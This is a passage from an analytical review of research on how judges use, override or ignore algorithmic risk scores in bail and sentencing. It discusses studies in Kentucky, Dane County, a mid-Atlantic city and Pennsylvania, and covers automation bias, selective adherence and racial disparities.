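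Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. This may have been sensible, since a judge who ignored the score lost very little information about who would reoffend. The tool's area under the curve was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of pure guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with more data and a more flexible method, and it reached only 0.591. Low-level nonviolent offenders are too similar for any formula to separate them well.

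Virginia designed its sex offender scores to allow longer sentences and never shorter ones, yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced them. This supports Albright's idea about blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they had previously been afraid to show. Several judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender whose crimes featured in American political advertisements in the 1980s. However, Virginia convicts relatively few sex offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac had no direct test of the judges' motives.

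Virginia's evidence is harder to interpret than Kentucky's for two reasons. Judges received the score and the recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell which one judges responded to. Prosecutors also influence sentences, and they may account for some of the apparent judicial leniency towards young defendants.

### The Dane County experiment

Imai, Greiner and others ran the first randomised trial of a risk assessment instrument in real court hearings. A clerk numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge received the printout from the Public Safety Assessment. Prosecutors therefore could not steer a case into either group. The printout contained the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn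 account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers.

Imai and colleagues found that the printout made almost no difference to the overall pattern of decisions. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in 943 cases without the printout and 705 in 948 cases with it. But these totals conceal some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. A preprint of the article, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), lists the number of cases of each kind:

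| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement with the tool | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when given a printout of it, so the printout raised agreement by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). The printout could move the judge to agree with the tool only in the 30% of cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed. A net increase of 5.6 points means that it did so in at least 19% of those cases. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as a third.

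The judge followed the tool's recommendation more often when given the printout. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. Some defendants did worse because of the printout and others did better, and the two effects cancelled out in the totals. Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the printout made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores, with little effect on racial differences, but they treat these results as only suggestive.

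Measuring whether the printout reduced the judge's mistakes is difficult, because nobody can observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because, apart from chance, the groups with and without the printout contain the same share of people who would commit a crime if they received a signature bond. If fewer of these people received one in one group, correspondingly more must have received cash bail. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either group's error rate. In Imai and colleagues' data, 22.4% of defendants received a signature bond and reoffended when the judge had no printout, compared with 21.3% when the judge had one, a difference well within the range of chance.

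Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the printout did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. A large language model they tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse. An average error rate cannot show whether judges' overrides were better than their other decisions.

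How far these results apply elsewhere depends heavily on how many judges took part. Imai and colleagues' description of the experiment mentions only "the judge" and gives no number. If one or two people made most of the decisions, the trial mainly measured their habits. The 1,891 cases make the estimates for this court more precise, but they cannot show how judges in general respond to a risk score.

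The published results also cover only the first 12 months of an experiment that assigned cases for about 30 months. The same court handled cases with and without the printout. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may begin to weigh missed court dates as the tool does, even in cases without one. This would make decisions in the two groups more alike, so the tool's influence would look smaller than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not affect later ones. They used only each defendant's first case to make this assumption more plausible, but that would not stop a judge from learning the tool's general approach.

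### Has the research ruled out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that algorithmic tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They base this mainly on the null result in Dane County, high override rates in several studies and the declining use of the scores in Virginia. They think these findings should calm fears that the tools are causing automation bias in courts.

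The Kentucky study is not in their list of references, and it is hard to reconcile with "at most modest". A statewide rise of 15 percentage points is a large effect for a recommendation that judges could reject in two words. Albright also cites Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where officers released half as many people after the government removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop, but this research also suggests that officials can depend heavily on a recommendation.

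Some of the review's evidence is also less reassuring than its summary suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, by Viljoen and colleagues, as showing small reductions in incarceration, but the combined odds ratio was 0.63. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that ratio lowers the share to 39%, a substantial reduction. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

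Frequent overrides are only weak evidence that judges don't over-rely on algorithms. Kentucky's judges rejected the state's advice about half the time but were still strongly influenced by it. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool 75.5% of the time when shown its printout and 70% of the time when not, which shows that the judge gave the tool some weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% figure as the adherence rate in the treatment group, where the judge saw the printout.

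However, the Kentucky study does not show that judges relied too much on the recommendation, because Albright did not measure how many of the additional lenient decisions were mistakes. Of these studies, only the Dane County trial used random assignment to test for errors. The judge's decisions there moved closer to the tool's recommendations without becoming measurably less accurate. This is some evidence against serious over-reliance in one county, but a trial of this size could have missed a small rise in errors. The review is therefore right that nobody has demonstrated widespread automation bias among judges, but its claim that the tools have little influence is too broad.

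### How a small average can hide a large influence

A recommendation can change a decision only when the judge is already close to deciding the other way. In the worked example above, protection from blame affected only defendants with a 12.5% to 20% chance of misconduct. The judge would have released those with a 5% chance anyway, and still demanded money from those with a 40% chance. If one defendant in ten falls in the 12.5% to 20% range, a recommendation that changes the outcome for all of them changes only 10% of the court's decisions. If half of those changes are towards release and half towards detention, the overall detention rate stays the same.

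The Dane County trial could easily have missed effects of this kind if it had counted only signature bonds. With about 945 cases in each group, a change of less than about four percentage points in the share of signature bonds would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing decisions with the tool's recommendations revealed more because it separated cases in which the tool recommended strictness from those in which it recommended leniency.

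Kentucky's average effect was large because the recommendation was lenient in nine cases out of ten and most judges had been strict, so it could change many decisions, almost all in the same direction. The share of defendants who avoided money bail rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, not just near the cut-off. A case can be close for the judge even when the score is far from any boundary, such as when the charge is serious but the defendant has no record. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge and the tool already agreed in most cases. Where they differed, the tool was usually harsher, and a recommendation of cash bail gives a judge who wants to release someone no protection from blame.

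The source of a recommendation may also matter. Kentucky's judges could tell an angry public that the legislature had advised them to release the defendant. A printout from the clerk's office carries less authority. A tool has no influence if judges don't look at it, as happened with a sentencing instrument in Pennsylvania. No study has yet given judges the same recommendation from different authorities, so the effect of the source is unknown.

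A wrong recommendation is more dangerous for a defendant the more undecided the judge would otherwise be. A judge who already considers a defendant harmless will rarely jail them because of a scoring mistake. In a close case, the same mistake can decide the outcome, and the judge may have no strong view that would prompt her to check the score.

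## When judges depart from a recommendation, do they correct errors?

In a study of 62 American bail judges, about nine in ten made their decisions less accurate by overriding the algorithm, and the rest made theirs more accurate. In two other studies, where the researchers knew the advice was faulty, the people who received it corrected some of the errors and followed others.

### Why wrong overrides are hard to find

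If a judge jails a man whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can find out whether her override was a mistake, because researchers can observe misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) only among people who were released. This selective-outcome problem affects any attempt to grade judges against a tool.

Studying only released defendants can be misleading. Judges choose whom to release, so released defendants with low scores are not typical of all defendants with low scores. If judges are good at detaining dangerous people whom the tool has missed, the low scorers they release will make the tool look more accurate than it is. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated how much the results depend on the missing outcomes of detained defendants, assuming first that all of them would have behaved well and then that all would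 have misbehaved. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

Judges may also have aims that the tool ignores, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient towards young offenders. Overriding the tool for such a reason isn't a failed prediction. Such aims make sentencing decisions especially hard to evaluate. Bail has a narrower purpose, while sentencing also involves balancing retribution and mercy, which is hard to measure, as Arnold, Dobbie and Yang point out in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018).

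Even in a bail case, a judge can accept the tool's ranking of defendants and disagree only about how much risk justifies detention. If she is more lenient and releases more people than the tool recommends, more of them will probably miss court or be rearrested, even if she is a good judge of risk.

### Comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided using a risk assessment tool between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of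 the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

The law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which gives researchers a standard to grade them by. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

- effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same release rate

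A positive result means the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made her decisions less accurate. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants. An algorithm that also released 80 would choose the 80 with the lowest scores. She agrees with it about 70 of them, but jails the other ten and releases ten people with higher scores instead. Three of those higher-scoring ten commit misconduct, whereas only one of the ten she jailed would have. Her disagreements therefore add two cases of misconduct among the 80 people released, or 2.5 percentage points.

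Researchers can count the three, but nobody can observe the one. Angelova and colleagues estimated what was missing in three steps:

1. They took all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, they worked out what share of this group the judge released and how many of the released people got into trouble.
2. They drew a line through the 62 judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how often the group would misbehave if a judge released everyone in it, which is what an algorithm with its cut-off at that score would do.
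3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The method works because chance largely decided which judge a defendant faced. The court ran day and night with about 60 judges on rotating shifts, and defendants arrested at the same time and place could come before any of several judges. The judges therefore saw similar people, apart from chance differences, yet their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases come close to showing how the low-scoring defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

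The estimates still depend on how the line extends beyond the most lenient judge. A straight line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges released all defendants, while a more flexible one gives 13.5%. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the few remaining defendants. This hardly changed their main result.

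### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of judges' discretion on misconduct | +2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 |

The increase of 2.4 percentage points is about 15% of the average misconduct rate. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. These headline figures have not changed since the first draft (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), and the abstract of the journal article (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) repeats the 90% and the 10%. A more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built from the same facts would have done better than 95% of the judges.

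The comparison with random release has attracted attention because it implies that most judges could have done better by deciding at random. It is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. With a standard error of 14 points, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

The comparison also depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. Among the 83% who were released, 15.9% misbehaved. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and so that judges were jailing safer people than they released. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which is nearly the whole gap between 14.7% and 15.9%. If the true figure were 15.9%, judges would still have done only about as well as chance on average.

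A judge who does worse than the algorithm can still be right in most of her overrides. In the example above, seven of the ten people she released against the algorithm's ranking behaved well. She would see how those ten turned out but learn nothing about the nine people she jailed unnecessarily, so her judgment would look sound to her. In the mid-Atlantic city, she might not even see the three failures, because when a released defendant was arrested again, the new case generally went to a different judge.

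Most of the harm from poor overrides probably falls on the people in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the algorithm had made the decisions at the judges' own release rates, the city would have had about 300 fewer cases of misconduct a year, worth about $2.8 million. They estimate that the city could instead have released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, without raising the misconduct rate. They value those extra releases at $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, though this figure depends on the same uncertain 14.7%.

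The judges may have done poorly because they were pursuing a different goal from the one the study measured. A judge who cares only about violence, for example, might seem careless in a study that also counts missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% within every group of defendants they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

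These checks do not cover every legitimate reason for an override. In Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil objects that algorithms answer simple questions and often ignore more important ones. A judge might knowingly accept a higher risk and release a mother because nobody else can look after her children. The law in this city does not allow that reason, so the study is right to count the decision against the judge by the court's own standard, though many people would still call it a good decision.

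Money bail is a more serious complication, because the study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay, whatever the judge intended. A judge may set bail at an amount she expects a low-risk defendant to afford, but overestimate his savings. A better understanding of risk would not have prevented his detention.

In the Dane County trial, the judge did better than the tool alone, which seems to point the other way. But Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that a single judge held all the hearings, so the results don't show how other judges would do. That judge may belong to the better tenth.

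The two studies also make different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County tool with its own cut-offs, and it did badly mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so they would not have counted that against the tool. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice if officials set its cut-offs too strictly.

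### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persist over time, so luck does not explain them. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half, it was on average 0.69 points above it in the later half.

The researchers then labeled judges "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The "high-skill" label is generous, since it can include a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse. As a group, however, the high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5 points.

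Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores, like Courts A and B in the opening example. Years of experience, gender, race, political party, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor made no significant difference either. The only significant difference was that former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 11.8). Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but with 62 judges and so many traits compared, one result of this size could easily be chance.

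A study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, described in Inquest by one of its two researchers, found that judges who had been police officers or prosecutors were about 4% more likely to order detention. This shows that those judges were more severe, but not that they were less accurate.

The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to both the judges and the tool. If the judges had always decided as predicted, both groups would have done equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges actually did worse than their predicted decisions, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so the high-skill judges must have found something useful in the individual case.

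The low-skill judges were much less willing than the others to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which helps much in predicting misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, although these facts do predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues don't publish the figures behind these claims about risk, so readers can't check them.

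Low-skill judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal, even though such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. High-skill judges' release rate did not change. Most of the additional people detained were people the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

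The groups also preferred different conditions of release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail, and they performed especially badly when they did. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol treatment or no contact with the victim. Some of their advantage may therefore come from reducing the risks they recognised. The data don't distinguish a defendant whose treatment kept him out of trouble from one whom the judge correctly identified as safe.

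Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered when deciding on money bail, and 28 replied. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. So few self-reports would be weak evidence alone, but they match the pattern in the court records.

### When the advice itself was faulty

The tool in the mid-Atlantic city was working as its designers intended. Its mistakes were predictions that turned out wrong, and nobody could have identified them on the day of the hearing. Courts also receive recommendations that are wrong because somebody added up the points incorrectly or a program read the wrong data. In those cases, a judge who overrides the recommendation can correct a definite error.

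Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied miscalculated sentencing guidelines in Maryland. Sentences moved in the direction of the errors, but high and low errors did not have equal effects. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. The low errors may have suited them. Albright argues that a recommendation can shield a judge from blame for a lenient decision. A miscalculated recommendation would give the same protection as a correct one, as long as nobody checked the calculation.

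The hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores in both directions. They often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, and they were more likely to drop a high-risk case when the county's tool had flagged it by mistake, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Maryland's judges seem to have been more selective, mainly resisting errors that would have made them harsher. If judges elsewhere behave the same way, they will usually follow errors that agree with their court's habits, which are also the errors a court will find hardest to notice afterwards.

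The call workers had several advantages over bail judges. Much of the fault in Allegheny County came from database queries that wrongly returned zeros. If a query failed on criminal records, for instance, the program treated an adult with several convictions as having none. Workers could still see the missing information because they could open the same records themselves, with hundreds of items on the family. They had also heard the caller's account.

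Nobody expected workers to follow the county tool's score every time. The tool predicted whether a child would later be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again, and it displayed the highest score for any child on the case. To decide whether to investigate now, workers also had to consider the allegation itself and whether the county had recently visited the family.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less information to work with. They generally decided from the written report before hearing from the defendant or the lawyers. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. The report listed the facts behind the scores, and the judges had training in the scoring system, so they could have caught an addition error. But they could not look up whether a defendant would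 return to court. Call workers did better than a miscalculated score by consulting records, whereas bail judges had to predict better than a correctly calculated one with only a few extra lines of text, so it is not surprising that most of them failed.

This also limits what the mid-Atlantic results can show about other courts. A judge who questions the defendant, hears from both lawyers and has time to call an employer would have more useful information than these judges had, but also more distractions. No study has yet made the same comparison in a court with full bail hearings.

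### Whose recommendations judges override

Even if overrides were accurate on average, they could do harm by falling mainly on one group. An earlier Kentucky paper by Albright, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises, found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the state brought in its tool. The gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

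The first cause can widen a racial gap even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants for whom the tool recommends leniency. In the first, 900 are white and 100 are Black, and judges follow the tool in 80% of cases. In the second, 500 are white and 500 are Black, and judges follow it in 40%. Judges in each county treat Black and white defendants identically, but across both counties 66% of white defendants receive the lenient decision, compared with 47% of Black defendants. Teaching judges about racial bias would not narrow this gap, so the state would have to ask why judges in the second county reject the advice so often.

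The second cause is closer to selective adherence, since judges treated Black and white defendants differently at the same risk level. But two people labelled "moderate" can have quite different records and charges. The finding would be stronger if the defendants being compared had the same charge and the same detailed score. O'Neil goes much further in Courthouse News, mentioning studies showing that judges listen to algorithms only for white defendants. Albright's results do not support a claim that broad, because Kentucky's judges also followed the tool for many Black defendants, though less often.

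The mid-Atlantic data suggest one way such differences arise. After a shocking case, judges' release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, while their rate for white defendants barely changed, even though the tool's scores had stayed the same. A judge who reacts like this may believe she is being careful, and a court that looked only at her yearly totals would miss the effect because it fades within a few shifts.

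Class seems to matter in a similar way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan as evidence that uneven compliance with a tool can widen the gap between poor and rich defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained against the tool's advice were more likely to be homeless or have no telephone number than those released on its advice. This comparison does not adjust for differences in their records. But low-skill judges penalised a missing telephone number even among defendants with the same score and similar histories, and poor people are presumably more likely to lack one. Money bail adds to the problem because a judge who doubts a recommendation can set bail, and release then depends on what the defendant can afford.

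Judges can override recommendations without treating groups unequally. In Allegheny County, introducing the tool did not significantly change racial or economic disparities. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have among defendants equally likely to misbehave, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. Courts therefore don't generally seem to have to choose between accurate overrides and equal treatment. Habits that reduce a judge's accuracy, such as reacting to the last terrible case, also seem to reduce fairness.

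### Discretion as safeguard and as source of error

Allegheny County provides the best argument for letting people override a tool. A fault in the county's scores went unnoticed for some time after their introduction, but workers' own judgment protected some of the affected families. If the county had automated the decision, every wrong score would have become a wrong decision. Angelova and colleagues' estimate does not include the value of this protection, because they studied a tool with no known fault.

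The case against discretion is that tools usually work as designed, and most people who override a tool when it is working do harm. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings in other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of the cases in which doctors departed from atrial fibrillation guidelines had no measurable justification. As an exception, they cite doctors and their close relatives, who follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

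A rough calculation helps compare the two arguments. Suppose discretion adds 2.4 points of misconduct when the tool works, as in the mid-Atlantic city, and prevents a 10-point increase when the tool is faulty. Discretion then lowers misconduct overall only if the tool is faulty more than about 19% of the time (2.4 ÷ 12.4). If judges prevented only half of that increase, the threshold would be about 32%. Few courts would knowingly keep a tool that failed so often. But the calculation counts only misconduct, and a court that bans overrides also loses an early sign that something is wrong with the tool.

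Pressing judges to follow the tool more closely does not reliably help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges followed the algorithm more closely only where its advice was harsh, which fits the idea that they use recommendations to avoid blame. This also makes the finding a poor test of what would happen if they followed the lenient advice as well.

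As a compromise, courts could let only the better judges override the tool, but they would probably struggle to identify those judges. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every decision-maker, which supports treating judges differently. They could estimate how many judges do better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones do. They had an average of about 600 cases per judge and near-random assignment, and most court administrators trying to identify the better judges would have neither.

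## How does the professional culture of judges shape their response?

Experience, political party and legal education explained little about which of the 62 bail judges used their discretion well. Sociologists who study courts look instead at the habits judges share with colleagues and at what judges think their job is. Their research explains why many judges bypass risk assessment instruments, but it offers much less evidence that judges bypass the bad ones in particular.

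### Courts as workplaces

In a criminal court, the same judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation staff deal with each other every day. Sociologists call them the courtroom workgroup. Over time they come to agree on what an ordinary burglary deserves, how long a hearing should take and which arguments waste everyone's time. If the group expects money bail for a certain charge, a judge who follows a recommendation for release has to disappoint people she works with daily.

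American bail hearings leave little room for anything outside the routine. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, describes a fixed order in four large courts. A pretrial officer presents the risk score, the lawyers summarise the evidence and recommend an outcome, and the judge rules. Court staff and lawyers most often said that a hearing lasts five minutes.

Local norms can outweigh a tool's recommendations. In 2016 a journalist reviewed more than 1,500 bail decisions in Chicago and found that judges had departed from a new tool's recommendations 85% of the time. They set bail for 98% of people charged with gun possession, while the tool recommended it in about 5% of such cases. These departures may reflect a shared view of gun crime rather than an assessment of the tool's scores.

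Discretion is also part of how judges see themselves. The law lets them choose a sentence or release conditions to fit the person, and many judges think this choice separates them from clerks. They may resent even an accurate formula if it seems to make the choice for them.

Decoupling happens when an organisation formally adopts a tool and gets credit for the reform, but its staff carry on working as before. For example, a court that prints a score in every file has decoupled the tool from its decisions if nobody reads the score.

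Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, found decoupling when she observed work in courts and online newsrooms. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), journalists and legal professionals limited the effect of algorithms on their work in similar ways, by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly. She told Stanford News that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think" (*Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, 2017). Journalists have no tradition of judicial independence, so the similarity suggests that much of what looks like judicial resistance is common among professionals whose work algorithms affect.

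*Technologies of Crime Prediction*, by Brayne and Christin, draws on fieldwork in a midsized criminal court and a large urban police department. People in both places resented predictive algorithms because they feared losing their professional skills and being watched more closely by managers. They responded with foot-dragging and with data obfuscation, which means manipulating a system's data until it is useless. Their fear of surveillance is plausible, because once a court records every score next to every decision, a supervisor or a journalist can count how often each judge released someone with a high score.

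Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. A judge who always followed the score would hand some of her discretion to whoever entered the data. Their evidence on courts comes from a single court, so it shows how this kind of resistance works but not how common it is.

### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

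*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) gives the fullest account of a court tool that failed because judges did not use it. In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk assessment instrument to help judges find people who could receive an alternative to the usual sentence. The Commission introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020.

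The instrument adds up points for age, gender, previous convictions, juvenile record and type of offence. A person under 21 gets 5 points for age, and a person over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18 and places the defendant in a low, typical or high risk category. The judge sees neither the total nor the category. A small box on the sentencing guideline form reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to find out more about the defendant, usually by ordering a presentence report.

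The tool could therefore change a sentence only if the judge noticed the label, ordered a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and changed her mind because of what it contained. Pruss found that all three steps were rare.

By her count, she interviewed 23 people. Fifteen were judges in five counties, including those containing Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and the rest were probation officers and Commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". The Commission's own data supported their view, since judges ordered reports as often after the tool was introduced as before.

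Pruss traces this to three features of the organisation around the judges. The first is county norms about presentence reports. Some judges ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases, and some almost never, and none of them wanted to change. Their habits depended on how useful the local reports were. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, judges could learn much of what a report contained by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, probation officers already included a more detailed risk assessment in their reports. One judge there, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the county's tool to the state's.

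The Commission had also removed most of what a judge might have used. An earlier version of the tool had shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. The Commission dropped the most controversial parts one at a time until only the small box was left. Activists considered this a victory because the weaker tool could do less damage. Judges found nothing in it to help them, and one wanted to see the calculation behind the result.

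Poor communication made things worse. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Thirteen of the 15 judges had some misconception about the tool, such as thinking that it showed them risk scores or covered drink-driving cases. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss, and was presumably recorded as trained.

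The judges also often talked about their role. About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. One judge with more than ten years' experience said within ten seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine judges said that judges don't like being told what to do, but did not think this applied to themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges.

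Pruss treats distrust and threatened autonomy as secondary causes. Most of the judges wanted more data, and nearly all said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Both are good arguments for her view. She also points out that doubts about the tool's predictions came up only later in the interviews, when she asked about other concerns, but this is weaker evidence because her interview guide left the general questions about risk assessment until near the end.

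Some judges had a sound reason to reject the tool's advice. A presentence report could take 60 days or longer, so a judge who ordered one to consider leniency for a low-risk defendant facing a minor sentence might keep that person in jail for two extra months. One judge refused to hold anyone for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". This counts as resistance in the sense used here because the judge understood what the recommendation would do and rejected it for that reason, whereas the judges who did not know where to find the label avoided the same harm by luck.

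Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. She is open about her activism against this kind of technology, which might have influenced what she asked and how she interpreted the answers. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so the sample probably makes judges look better informed than they were. Pruss's explanation of why judges ignored the tool is less certain, since it relies on what a few people reported about their own motives.

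### Using the score when it helps

The judges in Esthappan's study relied on risk scores that helped them cope with heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties or public criticism, and set the others aside. In 2022 and 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the judges who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts, 44% of the total, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Workload can change how a judge uses a score. When he has time, a judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown looks for the reasons behind a high score and decides whether he agrees. But when he has run into court without preparing, he turns straight to the number because he has no time to read the file, so an error is most likely to get past him on his busiest days.

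Judges have the difficult legal task of imposing the least restrictive conditions they can while protecting the public. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged over a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She disregarded the defendant's score, which was high because of a long record. Esthappan later watched her handle the case of a man with a low score who faced a battery charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. She interrupted his lawyer and ordered detention.

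Both decisions are easy to defend, since an old record may reveal little about a 62-year-old and the instrument did not take weapons into account. But Judge Garcia had strong views about both charges before she considered the scores, and Esthappan found that many judges used their moral view of a charge to decide whether a score was legitimate. A judge who practices this selective adherence will catch errors only when they conflict with her opinion of the charge.

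Judges also used scores when explaining their decisions to the public. Most hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, the judge would rule "despite" it and add a brief comment on the case. Judge Hall admitted using the score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up.

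Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores mainly to make punitive decisions look legitimate. Judge Hall, however, used a score to defend leniency, much as Albright's theory of blame would predict. The interviews cannot show which use is more common, because Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected release decisions.

Judges were more sceptical of the scores in the southern county, where they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared them. Elsewhere, judges had closer relationships with these officers and fewer doubts. A judge who knows that an officer is careful can reasonably trust them to copy a criminal record correctly, but a good relationship with the officer is not evidence that the formula predicts well.

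### A check on the judge's hunch

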